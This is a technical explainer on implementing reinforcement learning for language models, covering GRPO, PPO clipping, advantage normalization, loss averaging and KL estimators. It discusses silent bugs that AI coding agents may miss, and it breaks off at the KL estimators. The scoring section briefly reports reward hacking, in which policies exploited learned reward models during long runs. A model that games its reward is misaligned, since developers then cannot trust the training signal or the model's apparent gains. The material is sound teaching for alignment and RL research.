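# Implementation details of reinforcement learning for language models, and how well AI agents handle them

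## How a language-model reinforcement learning run works, and why its faults are silent

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts. A program or a second model gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded attempts more probable. For a language model, an attempt is a stretch of text, such as an answer to a question, a computer program, or a whole exchange with a browser or terminal. Developers usually apply RL after pre-training on large amounts of text, and often after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example answers without a reward.

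RL on language models has two main uses. In RL from human feedback, the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. In RL on verifiable tasks, the reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the known solution. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) applied RL on verifiable tasks to a model that had gone through no SFT. During the run, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

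The mathematics of reinforcement learning (RL) for language models fits on a page or two, but the software is much larger and involves many small choices that the published formulas don't specify. People now also give this engineering work to AI agents, which write code, launch jobs and read the output with little supervision. Many alignment experiments are RL runs, so it matters for alignment research whether agents get these choices right.

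### One training step

A run repeats one cycle, often thousands of times. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. A rollout is a completion sampled from the policy for training.

The cycle starts with sampling. A generation engine (software built to produce text quickly, such as vLLM or SGLang) uses a copy of the current weights to answer a batch of prompts. In the run above, it generated 16 answers to each question and 8,192 answers in each sampling phase. Each answer was initially limited to 32,768 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

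The pipeline then scores the answers. DeepSeek-AI used rules that gave one reward for a correct final answer or for code that passes its tests, and another for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags. It avoided reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in long runs, a failure known as reward hacking.

A raw reward doesn't show whether an answer was better than usual, since every answer to an easy question may earn a 1. The pipeline therefore converts rewards into advantages, which measure how much better a rollout did than some baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the standard algorithm, gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts the reward still to come at each token. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value model and uses the average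 reward of several answers to the same question, which reduces memory use. In *Lecture 4*, part of a course on post-training, Lambert counts four models for PPO: the policy, the value model, the reward model and a frozen reference model that the policy should stay close to. At 7 billion parameters each, their weights take up about 56 GB, before counting any gradients.

Next the training engine, typically FSDP or Megatron, runs the sampled text back through the model to get log-probabilities. At every position the model outputs a score for each token in its vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and the code takes the logarithm of the probability of the token that actually came next. Logarithms are necessary because the probability of a long answer is a product of thousands of numbers below 1, which a computer would round to zero, whereas their logarithms can be added.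 The scores at position *t* are for the token at position *t* + 1, so the code must shift one array by one place to line them up. People sometimes forget this shift, and the program still runs because the array shapes match, but it computes the wrong log-probabilities.

The pipeline computes log-probabilities under the sampling weights and the reference model once and stores them. It recomputes log-probabilities under the current policy at every update, because each update changes the policy.

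The loss then combines the log-probabilities and advantages, automatic differentiation computes its gradient, and the optimizer updates the weights. DeepSeek-AI randomly split each batch of 8,192 answers into 16 minibatches of 512 and took one optimizer step on each. The pipeline then copies the new weights to the generation engine (weight synchronization), and the cycle starts again. A library such as Ray passes data between the GPUs that generate and the GPUs that train, and packages such as TRL, verl, OpenRLHF and Open Instruct combine these parts into a pipeline that a researcher can run.

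### The objective

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the textbook behind the course, builds every algorithm in this family on one expression, the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, and $J(\theta)$ is the average reward the policy earns. $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to token $a_t$ after the text so far, $s_t$. $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in weight space that increases the quantity after it fastest, $A_t$ is the advantage, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over rollouts sampled from the policy. For each token, the formula takes the change in weights that would make the token more likely and multiplies it by the advantage, which measures how good the outcome was. If the advantage is negative,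 the change is reversed and makes the token less likely.

The logarithm appears because the gradient of a probability $p$ equals $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$. The average reward depends on $\theta$ through the probabilities of the rollouts, so computing its gradient exactly would require summing over all possible texts, which is infeasible. The identity turns that sum into an average over samples, which the pipeline can estimate from a few thousand rollouts. Because probabilities always sum to 1, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero under the policy's own samples. Subtracting a baseline from the reward therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled token, and can make the gradient estimate less noisy.

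GRPO computes the advantage of answer $i$ in a group of $G$ answers to one question as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of that answer and std is the standard deviation of the group. Suppose four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from it are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times, which average to 0.1875, and the square root of that is 0.433. So the correct answer gets 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, including the sensible opening lines of a solution that went wrong at the end.

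Implementations can differ even in this calculation. Lambert's lecture gives the population formula used above, which divides by $G$ inside the square root, but the accompanying code calls PyTorch's standard deviation function, which divides by $G - 1$ by default. For this group, the code would compute a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of about 1.5 and −0.5. With a fixed group size, the difference only rescales every update by the same factor, so it is nearly harmless, though other variants of the normalization are more harmful.

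Sampling is expensive, so one would like to take several updates on each batch. The trouble is that the policy gradient assumes rollouts from the current policy, and after one update they come from a slightly older one. PPO corrects for this with the importance ratio,

$$\rho_t = \frac{p_t^{\text{new}}}{p_t^{\text{old}}}$$

where $p_t^{\text{new}}$ is the probability of token $a_t$ under the current weights $\theta$, and $p_t^{\text{old}}$ is its probability under the weights that sampled the rollout. A token that has become 10% more likely since then has a ratio of 1.1. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed maximizing

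$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ c_t A_t\big)\right]$$

Here $c_t$ is the clipped ratio, which equals $\rho_t$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$ and stays at the nearer limit outside that range. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, the objective stops increasing once the token has become 1.2 times as likely. With a negative advantage, it stops increasing once the ratio falls below 0.8. Taking the minimum keeps the full gradient for tokens whose probability has moved the wrong way, so later updates can correct them. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the unclipped version averaged −0.39.

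*DeepSeekMath* puts the group advantage into the same clipped form:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ c_{i,t}A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)\right]$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio for its token $t$, and $c_{i,t}$ is that ratio after clipping. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. *DeepSeek-R1* writes the objective differently, with one ratio for the whole answer and no division by length. It also sets $\varepsilon$ to 10 for the first RL stage of its main model. This lets a ratio rise to 11 and makes the lower bound −9, which has no effect because a ratio of probabilities is never negative. DeepSeek-AI explains that a low $\varepsilon$ cuts off the gradient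 for many tokens and a high one risks instability. A programmer who followed one of these papers and took the missing settings from another would get a program that runs but implements an algorithm that none of the papers describes.

### On-policy data and a ratio that should equal 1

Data are on-policy when the weights being updated are the same ones that generated the rollouts, and off-policy otherwise. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update after each sampling phase, so its data were nominally on-policy and clipping had no effect. In the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run, the weights had already been updated 15 times since sampling when training reached the last of the 16 minibatches. Data also become off-policy when generation and training overlap, so that the generator uses old weights, or when the generation and training engines compute different probabilities from the same weights because their numerical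 precision or GPU code differs.

On the first update after sampling, the numerator and denominator of the importance ratio are computed from the same weights and the same text, so the ratio should be 1 for every token, whatever the model, task or rewards. The ratio still has a nonzero gradient. At that point the gradient of $\rho_t$ equals that of $\log \pi_\theta$, so the first PPO step is an ordinary policy-gradient step. The ratio is one of the very few quantities in an RL run whose correct value is known in advance. If it is 0.9 or 1.3, the two computations differ somewhere, perhaps in the weights, the sampling temperature or the handling of tokens.

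The check has limits, partly because its result depends on where the denominator comes from. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025) describes two modes in the verl package. In one, the training engine recomputes the old log-probabilities before the first update, so the ratio is 1 almost by construction, and a separate correction factor captures any gap between the engines. The other mode skips this extra pass and uses the generation engine's log-probabilities, so the ratio can differ from 1 before any learning has happened. The check also misses errors that affect the numerator and denominator equally, because they cancel. For example, if the code omits the one-place shift in both computations, the ratio will still be 1. A ratio that stays at 1 through later updates is a bad sign because, as Lambert points out, the code may be reusing stored log-probabilities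 where it should compute new ones.

### Why faults stay silent

Faults are easier to notice in a script that draws a chart. A misspelt column name stops the script with an error message and a line number, and swapped axes are visible in the chart. The programmer can change a line, run the script again and see within seconds whether the change worked.

*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) distinguishes crash bugs, which end in an exception, a hang or a memory error, from silent bugs, which produce no immediate symptom. According to the paper, no general test can catch silent bugs, because the correct output depends on the operation and its inputs. In an RL pipeline, a silent fault can be seen only in what the model learns, and sometimes it can't be seen at all.

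Most of these faults don't crash the run, because the array operations are still valid. A pipeline that trains on the prompt as well as the answer, or attaches the reward to a padding token at the end of the array, still multiplies arrays of compatible shapes and produces ordinary numbers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives an extreme case from fine-tuning, where the mask that marks which tokens the model should learn from can end up all zeros. The run continues, sometimes with a plausible loss curve, while the model learns nothing. Asserting that the mask has at least one nonzero entry turns this into an immediate error.

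The loss is also less informative than newcomers expect. In supervised training it measures error, so it should fall. In GRPO, the advantages in a group sum to zero, and every ratio is 1 on the first update. The policy part of the loss in *DeepSeekMath* is therefore zero for a batch of complete groups, however good or bad the policy is.

The remaining check is the reward curve, but reward can rise even in a broken run, because an update can help as long as it points roughly in the right direction. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that some widely used supervised-training software passed only the first slice of each batch's gradient to the optimizer. If the data are well shuffled, that slice is a noisier estimate of the correct direction, so a model can keep improving for a long time, though less than it should. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes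 a gradient computation in TRL that was wrong throughout the affected runs, while the loss fell and the metrics improved. A contributor found the error only by comparing the code with the published specification of DeepSeek-V3.

Such errors also occur in professional code. *TTrace* (2025), which presents a tool for checking distributed training, reproduced 11 silent bugs already reported on the issue pages of Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine. The tool also found three new bugs, all of which NVIDIA confirmed.

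Anyone who suspects that a run is underperforming has to work out whether the cause is a fault or bad luck. Two runs with identical code but different random seeds sample different rollouts and produce different results. Lambert says gradients in RL are orders of magnitude noisier than in supervised learning, because each is computed from a limited number of sampled attempts. When Schulman and colleagues widened the clipping band from 0.2 to 0.3, the average score fell from 0.82 to 0.70. Each of those figures averages 21 runs of a tiny network, and few people can afford 21 runs of a language model. A fault that lowered the score by a similar amount could easily be mistaken for a bad seed.

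Even a modest run can also take hours to show a trend, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. At about step 8,200, DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum answer length, and performance jumped. The curve had looked healthy before the change, so a team that never raised the limit would probably have considered the run successful, without noticing that the limit had kept its final performance somewhat lower.

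Coding agents do well on tasks like the chart script, where they can run the program, read the error, edit and try again. An RL pipeline gives them very little feedback to use in that loop. The agent has to know beforehand what the numbers should be, and it has to doubt a rising reward curve even though it looks like success. It also has to decide whether a disappointing result justifies another few hours of GPU time or only a second seed. Agents could do all of this in principle, since many of the checks are quick, but nothing in the run will prompt them to. In a minute or so, an agent can feed the advantage code the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 and check for an advantage of 1.73, or print the first importance ratio of a very small model.

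## Reward normalization, advantages and loss averaging

A pipeline can rescale a reward several times before using it to update the weights. It may standardize the reward model's scores, divide them by a running estimate of their spread, convert them into advantages within a group or a batch, and average the loss over tokens. A mistake that multiplies every term of every update by the same factor usually does little damage, because it acts like a slightly different learning rate. Factors that differ between questions, answers or tokens do more damage, because they change which behaviour the policy learns.

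### Reward scores and running statistics

Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers, and only the difference between the two scores enters its loss. The zero point is therefore arbitrary. A model whose scores lie between −6 and −4 can fit the preferences exactly as well as one whose scores lie between −1 and 1. To fix the scale, developers can score a sample of answers from the starting model, take the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of those scores, and use

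$$r' = \frac{r - m}{s}$$

Skipping this step causes problems if the pipeline also assigns fixed scores. Suppose every answer that reaches the length limit unfinished gets −1. If the other answers have raw scores around −5, the unfinished ones score highest in the batch, and the policy learns not to stop.

The scale also matters when the pipeline combines the reward with another term, such as the KL penalty. If no later step normalizes the reward, doubling it shifts the balance between the two as much as halving the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ would. GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which cancels any shift or positive scaling of the total reward. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, scores answers +1 and −1 where others use 1 and 0, but the advantages are the same. If the code only subtracted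 the mean, the advantages would be twice as large.

Scores drift as the policy improves, so some pipelines keep running statistics. After each batch they update the mean by

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \frac{n_b}{n + n_b}\,(\bar r_b - \mu)$$

where $n$ is the number of rewards seen so far, $n_b$ the number in the new batch and $\bar r_b$ their average. They update the variance in a similar way and divide by its square root. The estimate behaves badly when early rewards are nearly all the same. If one of the first 1,000 answers is correct, the mean is 0.001, the standard deviation is 0.032, and that one answer gets a normalized reward of 31.6. By the time half of all answers are correct, a correct answer is worth 1. A restart that loads the weights but not the statistics goes through this phase again, and separate statistics on each GPU can give the same answer different rewards on different machines.

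### Whitening advantages over a batch

PPO code commonly standardizes the advantages over the whole batch, which programmers call whitening:

$$A'_t = \frac{A_t - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \epsilon}$$

The mean and standard deviation should cover every answer token in the batch and no other tokens. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

The usual mistake in normalizing advantages is to include padding. Suppose 90% of the positions in the array are padding with an advantage of 0, and the real tokens' advantages have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The standard deviation over all positions is then 0.32, and dividing by it makes the real advantages about 3.2 times too large. The factor grows with the amount of padding, so batches with very uneven lengths lead to bigger steps.

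Without a value model, batch whitening also discards the comparison between answers to the same question. If a batch contains four correct answers to an easy question, each with reward 1, and four wrong answers to a hard one, each with reward 0, the batch mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The correct answers then get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Their contributions to the gradient roughly cancel over many batches, for the same reason that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but they add noise to each batch's gradient. GRPO subtracts the mean reward for each question instead, so all eight answers get an advantage of zero.

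### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

If a share $p$ of the answers in a group is correct, GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. With 7 of 8 correct, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the wrong answer gets −2.65 and each correct one gets 0.38. With 4 of 8 correct, the advantages are 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones.

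Using the sample standard deviation multiplies all of these advantages by $\sqrt{(G-1)/G}$, which is why the rollout with reward 1 in a group with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0 gets 1.5 instead of 1.73. The factor is 0.71 for groups of two and 0.97 for groups of 16, so it varies within a batch if the pipeline discards some rollouts and leaves groups of different sizes.

A group with equal rewards gives no training signal, because every reward equals the group mean and every advantage is therefore zero. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyzes a fix that adds artificial zero-reward answers to groups in which every answer was correct. By its formulas, which use the sample standard deviation, adding one failure to a group of eight correct answers gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.33, and adding eight failures gives each 0.97. According to the paper, the larger advantage doesn't improve performance.

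Dividing by the standard deviation makes nearly equal rewards more dangerous than equal ones. Suppose a reward model gives four answers 0.501, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.499. The standard deviation is about 0.0007, and the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as for rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A difference that may be pure noise therefore produces a full-sized update. A larger $\epsilon$ in the denominator reduces this effect, but it also reduces the effect of small differences that are real. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two, the division keeps only the sign of the reward difference, so the better answer gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1, however close their rewards were.

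The same thing happens when a pipeline adds small bonuses to a correctness reward. If all the answers in a group are wrong, only their bonuses differ, and dividing by the group's standard deviation makes those differences as large as those between right and wrong answers. *EFRame* (2025) describes wrong answers receiving a positive advantage for being shorter. For this reason, its experiments use binary rewards where possible.

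Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object to dividing by the standard deviation even for plain 0/1 rewards. Rewards for questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong have a small standard deviation, so dividing by it gives those questions more weight. They call this a difficulty bias. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), uses $r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)$ as the advantage, without the division. Lambert shows that multiplying this by $G/(G-1)$ gives the advantage used in RLOO, an older method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. For $G = 4$ answers with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, Dr. GRPO gives the correct answer an advantage of 0.75. Multiplying by 4/3 gives 1, the difference between its reward and the other three answers' average of 0.

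GRPO and Dr. GRPO both favour balanced questions, which the policy solves half the time, and Dr. GRPO favours them more. When 7 of 8 answers are correct, the absolute advantages add up to 66% of the total for a balanced question under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) states that the GRPO step scales with the standard deviation $\sigma$ and the Dr. GRPO step with $\sigma^2$. *What Broke & Why* describes very easy and very hard prompts as getting larger advantages than balanced ones. That is true of the single wrong answer among seven right ones (−2.65 under GRPO, against −1 in a balanced group), but not of the question as a whole, so the difficulty bias is easy to overstate.

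Whether the extra weight is a defect depends on how useful the extreme questions are for training. Lambert notes that a question with only one correct answer in the group may be exactly what the policy should learn from, and that removing the division by the standard deviation reduces its weight. The $\sigma$ paper simulated 6,000 prompts, each with a one-parameter policy and a starting difficulty drawn from a real mathematics dataset. After 150 steps, GRPO had raised the mean solve rate on the hardest quarter to 0.99, and it moved relatively faster than Dr. GRPO near the extremes. The simulation confirms the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the extra weight helps in a real language model, where questions share parameters and interfere with each other.

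Neither version fixes another error, caused by ignoring groups whose rewards are all equal. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that on very easy questions, correct answers in the remaining groups get too large an advantage. If the policy solves a question 99% of the time, a correct answer is only 0.01 better than average. But a group of eight with unequal rewards must contain a wrong answer, so its mean reward is at most 0.875 and its correct answers appear at least 0.125 better than average.

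### Averaging the loss over tokens

The code must then reduce thousands of token losses to one number. Write $\ell_{i,t}$ for the loss on token $t$ of answer $i$, $n_i$ for the number of tokens in that answer and $B$ for the number of answers. GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* defines it, averages within each answer and then across answers:

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}$$

DAPO averages over all tokens at once:

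$$\frac{\sum_i \sum_t \ell_{i,t}}{\sum_i n_i}$$

Dr. GRPO divides by a constant $L$, typically the maximum answer length:

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \frac{1}{L}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}$$

For a batch with one answer of 10 tokens and one of 1,000, and $L$ = 1,000, the weights are:

| Averaging | Each token of the 10-token answer | Each token of the 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Per sequence | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
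| Per token | 0.00099 | 0.00099 |
| Fixed constant | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

Suppose both answers are wrong and have an advantage of −1. Per-sequence averaging divides each answer's loss by its length, which has the same effect as multiplying its advantage by $1/n_i$. The effective advantage is then −0.1 for each token of the short answer and −0.001 for each token of the long one, so training pushes down the short answer's tokens 100 times as hard. When the policy can't solve a problem, this favors long wrong answers over short ones, while among correct answers it favors the short ones.

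The other two formulas use one denominator for every answer in the batch, which removes this preference. Under per-token averaging, each token gets less weight in a batch of long answers than in a batch of short ones, whereas dividing by a fixed constant gives each token the same weight in every batch. Under both formulas, a long answer still contributes more gradient in total because it has more tokens.

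Per-token averaging is also easy to break when the batch doesn't fit in GPU memory. The training engine then processes it in micro-batches and adds up the gradients before taking an optimizer step. Suppose one micro-batch contains 100 answer tokens and the other 900. Each token should have a weight of 1/1,000. If the code averages within each micro-batch and then averages the two results, each token in the small one gets a weight of 1/200 and each token in the large one gets 1/1,800, so a token's weight differs by a factor of nine depending on how the software split the batch. If the average loss is 1 on the first 100 tokens and 0 on the rest, the code reports 0.5 instead of 0.1. The fix is to sum the token losses and divide once by the token count of the full batch. Dividing by a fixed constant instead mostly avoids the problem, because the denominator doesn't depend on the micro-batch.

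The same error can arise between GPUs, each of which holds part of the batch. The training package Swift has separate options for this, described in its documentation page *Loss Types*. Its "dapo" option divides by the number of tokens across all processes, which gives every token the same weight. The formula in the DAPO paper instead divides by the number of tokens in one question's group of answers, so a question whose answers average 1,000 tokens gets a tenth as much weight per token as one whose answers average 100.

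### What Dr. GRPO and DAPO measured

Liu and colleagues examined five PPO codebases (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) and found that all of them divide the loss by answer length. The PPO objective has no such division, and they say this mismatch predates GRPO. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pre-training, where dividing by length is harmless because every sequence has the same fixed length.

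For their main comparison, they trained the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model on questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. Under both algorithms, answers grew longer as reward rose, but only GRPO's kept growing after reward levelled off. Dr. GRPO reached about the same accuracy, and its wrong answers were much shorter. A Llama-3.2-3B model with extra mathematical pre-training showed a similar difference in length.

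DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew longer throughout training, and many people took that as a sign of emerging reflection. Liu and colleagues argue that dividing the loss by answer length may account for part of the growth. They make a good case for the open-source reproductions, whose code they read. The case is less clear for R1-Zero, because the objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't divide by length, and the argument only applies if the code did so anyway. The main experiment also removed both divisions together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Their best-known result, 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs, came from a whole recipe applied to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so it is weak evidence for the effect of normalization alone.

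The DAPO experiments were larger, with the Qwen2.5-32B base model, 512 prompts per batch and 16 answers to each. The table of results adds one change at a time and gives the AIME 2024 score, averaged over 32 attempts:

| Configuration | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore the loss on truncated answers | 36 |
| + raise the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 | 38 |
| + penalize answers that approach the length limit | 41 |
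| + per-token averaging | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

DeepSeek's own RL run on the same base model had scored 47. The higher clipping limit is meant to help rare tokens. With a limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can only reach 0.012 before its gradient stops, while a token at 0.9 is effectively unconstrained. Dynamic sampling deals with groups that have equal rewards by drawing questions until the batch is full of groups containing both right and wrong answers. Without it, the number of useful questions shrinks as the policy improves, and the gradient becomes smaller and noisier.

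Per-token averaging added only one point, although *DAPO* credits it with more stable training and healthier growth in answer length. Like Liu and colleagues, *DAPO* argues that per-sequence averaging barely penalizes gibberish and repetition in very long answers. It adds that the model also learns too little from each token of good long answers. But one point on a 30-question exam is within the noise of most training runs. The table is also cumulative, so each gain depends on the changes before it, and dynamic sampling might have added less if it had come first. The two most cited fixes for GRPO also differ on dividing by the group's standard deviation, which *DAPO* keeps and Liu and colleagues remove.

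### The ablations in "Tricks or Traps?"

In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested such choices separately in one codebase. They trained the base and "aligned" (already post-trained) versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Each training set had 5,000 problems, and the sets ranged from grade-school arithmetic to hard problems from the DeepMath-103k dataset. Each step used 128 prompts with eight answers per prompt, and they evaluated the models on six mathematics benchmarks.

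On easy data, dropping the standard deviation from batch-level normalization made training more stable. The policy soon answered nearly everything correctly, so the rewards barely varied, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation made the gradients explode. On hard data the rewards stayed spread out, and dropping the standard deviation made little difference. The normalization that worked best on the base models subtracted the group mean and divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If a batch contains one group with 7 of 8 correct and one with 4 of 8, the batch standard deviation is 0.46. The one wrong answer in the first group then gets an advantage of −1.89, compared with −2.65 when dividing by the group's own standard deviation, and the answers in the second group get 1.08 and −1.08.

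Within a batch, the divisor is the same for every question, so the relative weights are the same as in Dr. GRPO. Only the overall step size differs, because the divisor changes from batch to batch.

*Tricks or Traps?* found that the best way to average the loss depends on the starting model. Per-token averaging helped Qwen3-8B-Base, especially on harder data, but per-sequence averaging did better on the aligned Qwen3-8B in most settings. The paper's Lite PPO recipe, which combines the batch-level divisor with per-token averaging, beat both GRPO and DAPO on the two base models.

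Other parts of DAPO had mixed results. Raising the clipping limit helped the aligned models but had little effect on the base models or hurt them, whereas in the DAPO paper it added two points on a base model. Clipping affected only about 0.3% of tokens in the Qwen3 base models, so changing the limit could make little difference. Ignoring truncated answers helped when answers were limited to about 8,000 tokens but helped much less at 20,000, although in the DAPO paper it added six points with a limit of 20,480.

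Model family, size and data all differ between the two papers, and any of these could explain the conflict. The evidence in *Tricks or Traps?* is also limited. It consists mostly of smoothed accuracy curves, and the published configuration lists a single random seed. RL improved the aligned models by only about 2%, so differences between the variants are hard to detect.

### What later work found

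At small scale the choice may not matter much. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 80 steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% on two seeds, against 52.6% for standard GRPO, a gap no bigger than the difference between seeds. However, 80 steps may be too few for a length bias to build up.

The explanation of the length bias has held up better. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a supervised variant trained on correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than one trained only on correct answers, as one would expect if long incorrect answers are penalized less than short ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct answers with training on incorrect ones. The length bias could have produced the results, so the paper repeated the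 comparison using Dr. GRPO, which removes that bias, and found the same trends.

Outside 0/1 rewards for mathematics, removing the standard deviation has had opposite effects. *GDPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with one reward for the correct call and another for the correct format. Averaged over five runs, the model trained with GRPO produced the correct format 76.33% of the time. Without the standard deviation, that fell to 0%, while average accuracy fell only slightly, from 30.18% to 29.26%. The paper's proposed method, which normalizes each reward separately, reached 80.66% correct format and 32.81% accuracy.

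*AlphaBet* (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air to forecast the probabilities of future events, and rewarded it with scoring rules under which honest probabilities earn the most on average. Dividing by the rewards' standard deviation made the forecasts steadily worse on those scores and too extreme, but left accuracy about the same. To see how this can happen, suppose an event has an 80% chance, the policy's forecasts cluster around 0.8, and the reward is minus the squared error. If the event occurs, the rewards differ little between forecasts, and training pushes the forecasts up slightly. If it doesn't, the rewards differ about four times as much, and the downward push is four times as large. Since the event occurs four times as often as not, the pushes balance at 0.8. The division makes both pushes the same size, so the more frequent upward pushes move the forecasts towards 1.

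### Settings and logged quantities that reveal the errors

The algorithm name in a configuration file doesn't determine which of these formulas runs. In TRL, `scale_rewards=False` turns off division by the standard deviation, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* lists three settings for Dr. GRPO, covering the loss average, the KL term and the standard deviation, so a user who changes only one gets a mix of GRPO and Dr. GRPO. inclusionAI's *grpo series*, which documents the AReaL package, lists batch-level advantage normalization for GRPO and cites *DeepSeekMath* as the source, although the formula in *DeepSeekMath* normalizes over the group.

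Standard logs help, but some of their averages hide the problem. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists the mean completion length, which combines right and wrong answers, and the average standard deviation of rewards within groups. If that average is 0.25, every group could have a standard deviation of 0.25, or half could have 0.5 and the other half 0, which gives no training signal. Normalized advantages are even less informative, because they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every group whose rewards differ at all, whether the differences are real or noise.

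| Error | What to log | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Length bias | Length of right and wrong answers separately | Wrong answers grow while reward is flat |
| Groups without signal | Share of groups with equal rewards | The share keeps rising |
| Amplified noise | Raw reward spread in each group | Tiny spreads alongside full-sized advantages |
| One reward drowned out | Mean of each reward separately | One curve stays flat while the total rises |
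| Distorted probabilities | Calibration next to accuracy | Forecasts become extreme, accuracy doesn't improve |
| Wrong standard deviation | Largest advantage in a group with one success in eight | 2.47 (sample) where the formula gives 2.65 |

Weighting micro-batches incorrectly has no clear effect on any of these curves. The programmer can detect the error by computing the gradient norm twice on one saved batch, once in a single pass and once in uneven micro-batches, without changing the model's weights. The two values should agree except for rounding.

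## The KL penalty and its estimators

The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. It matters most with a learned reward model, because that model was trained only on answers similar to the starting model's, and its scores for very different text are unreliable. A policy that drifts far enough can produce bad text that still scores well. The penalty also helps preserve skills that the reward doesn't measure.

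The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the policy to the reference model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. The policy that maximizes average reward minus $\beta$ times this quantity is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

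where $R(y)$ is the reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes this as tilting the reference model towards high-reward answers. Suppose one answer has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward of 1, and all others have a reward of 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the tilt multiplies its probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which brings it to 2%. With $\beta = 0.05$, the optimal policy gives that answer more than 99% of the time.

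### Three estimates of one number

Computing the KL exactly would require a sum over all possible answers, so pipelines estimate it from sampled tokens. Let $r$ be the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post that many RL codebases follow, compared three estimators:

$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \log r$$

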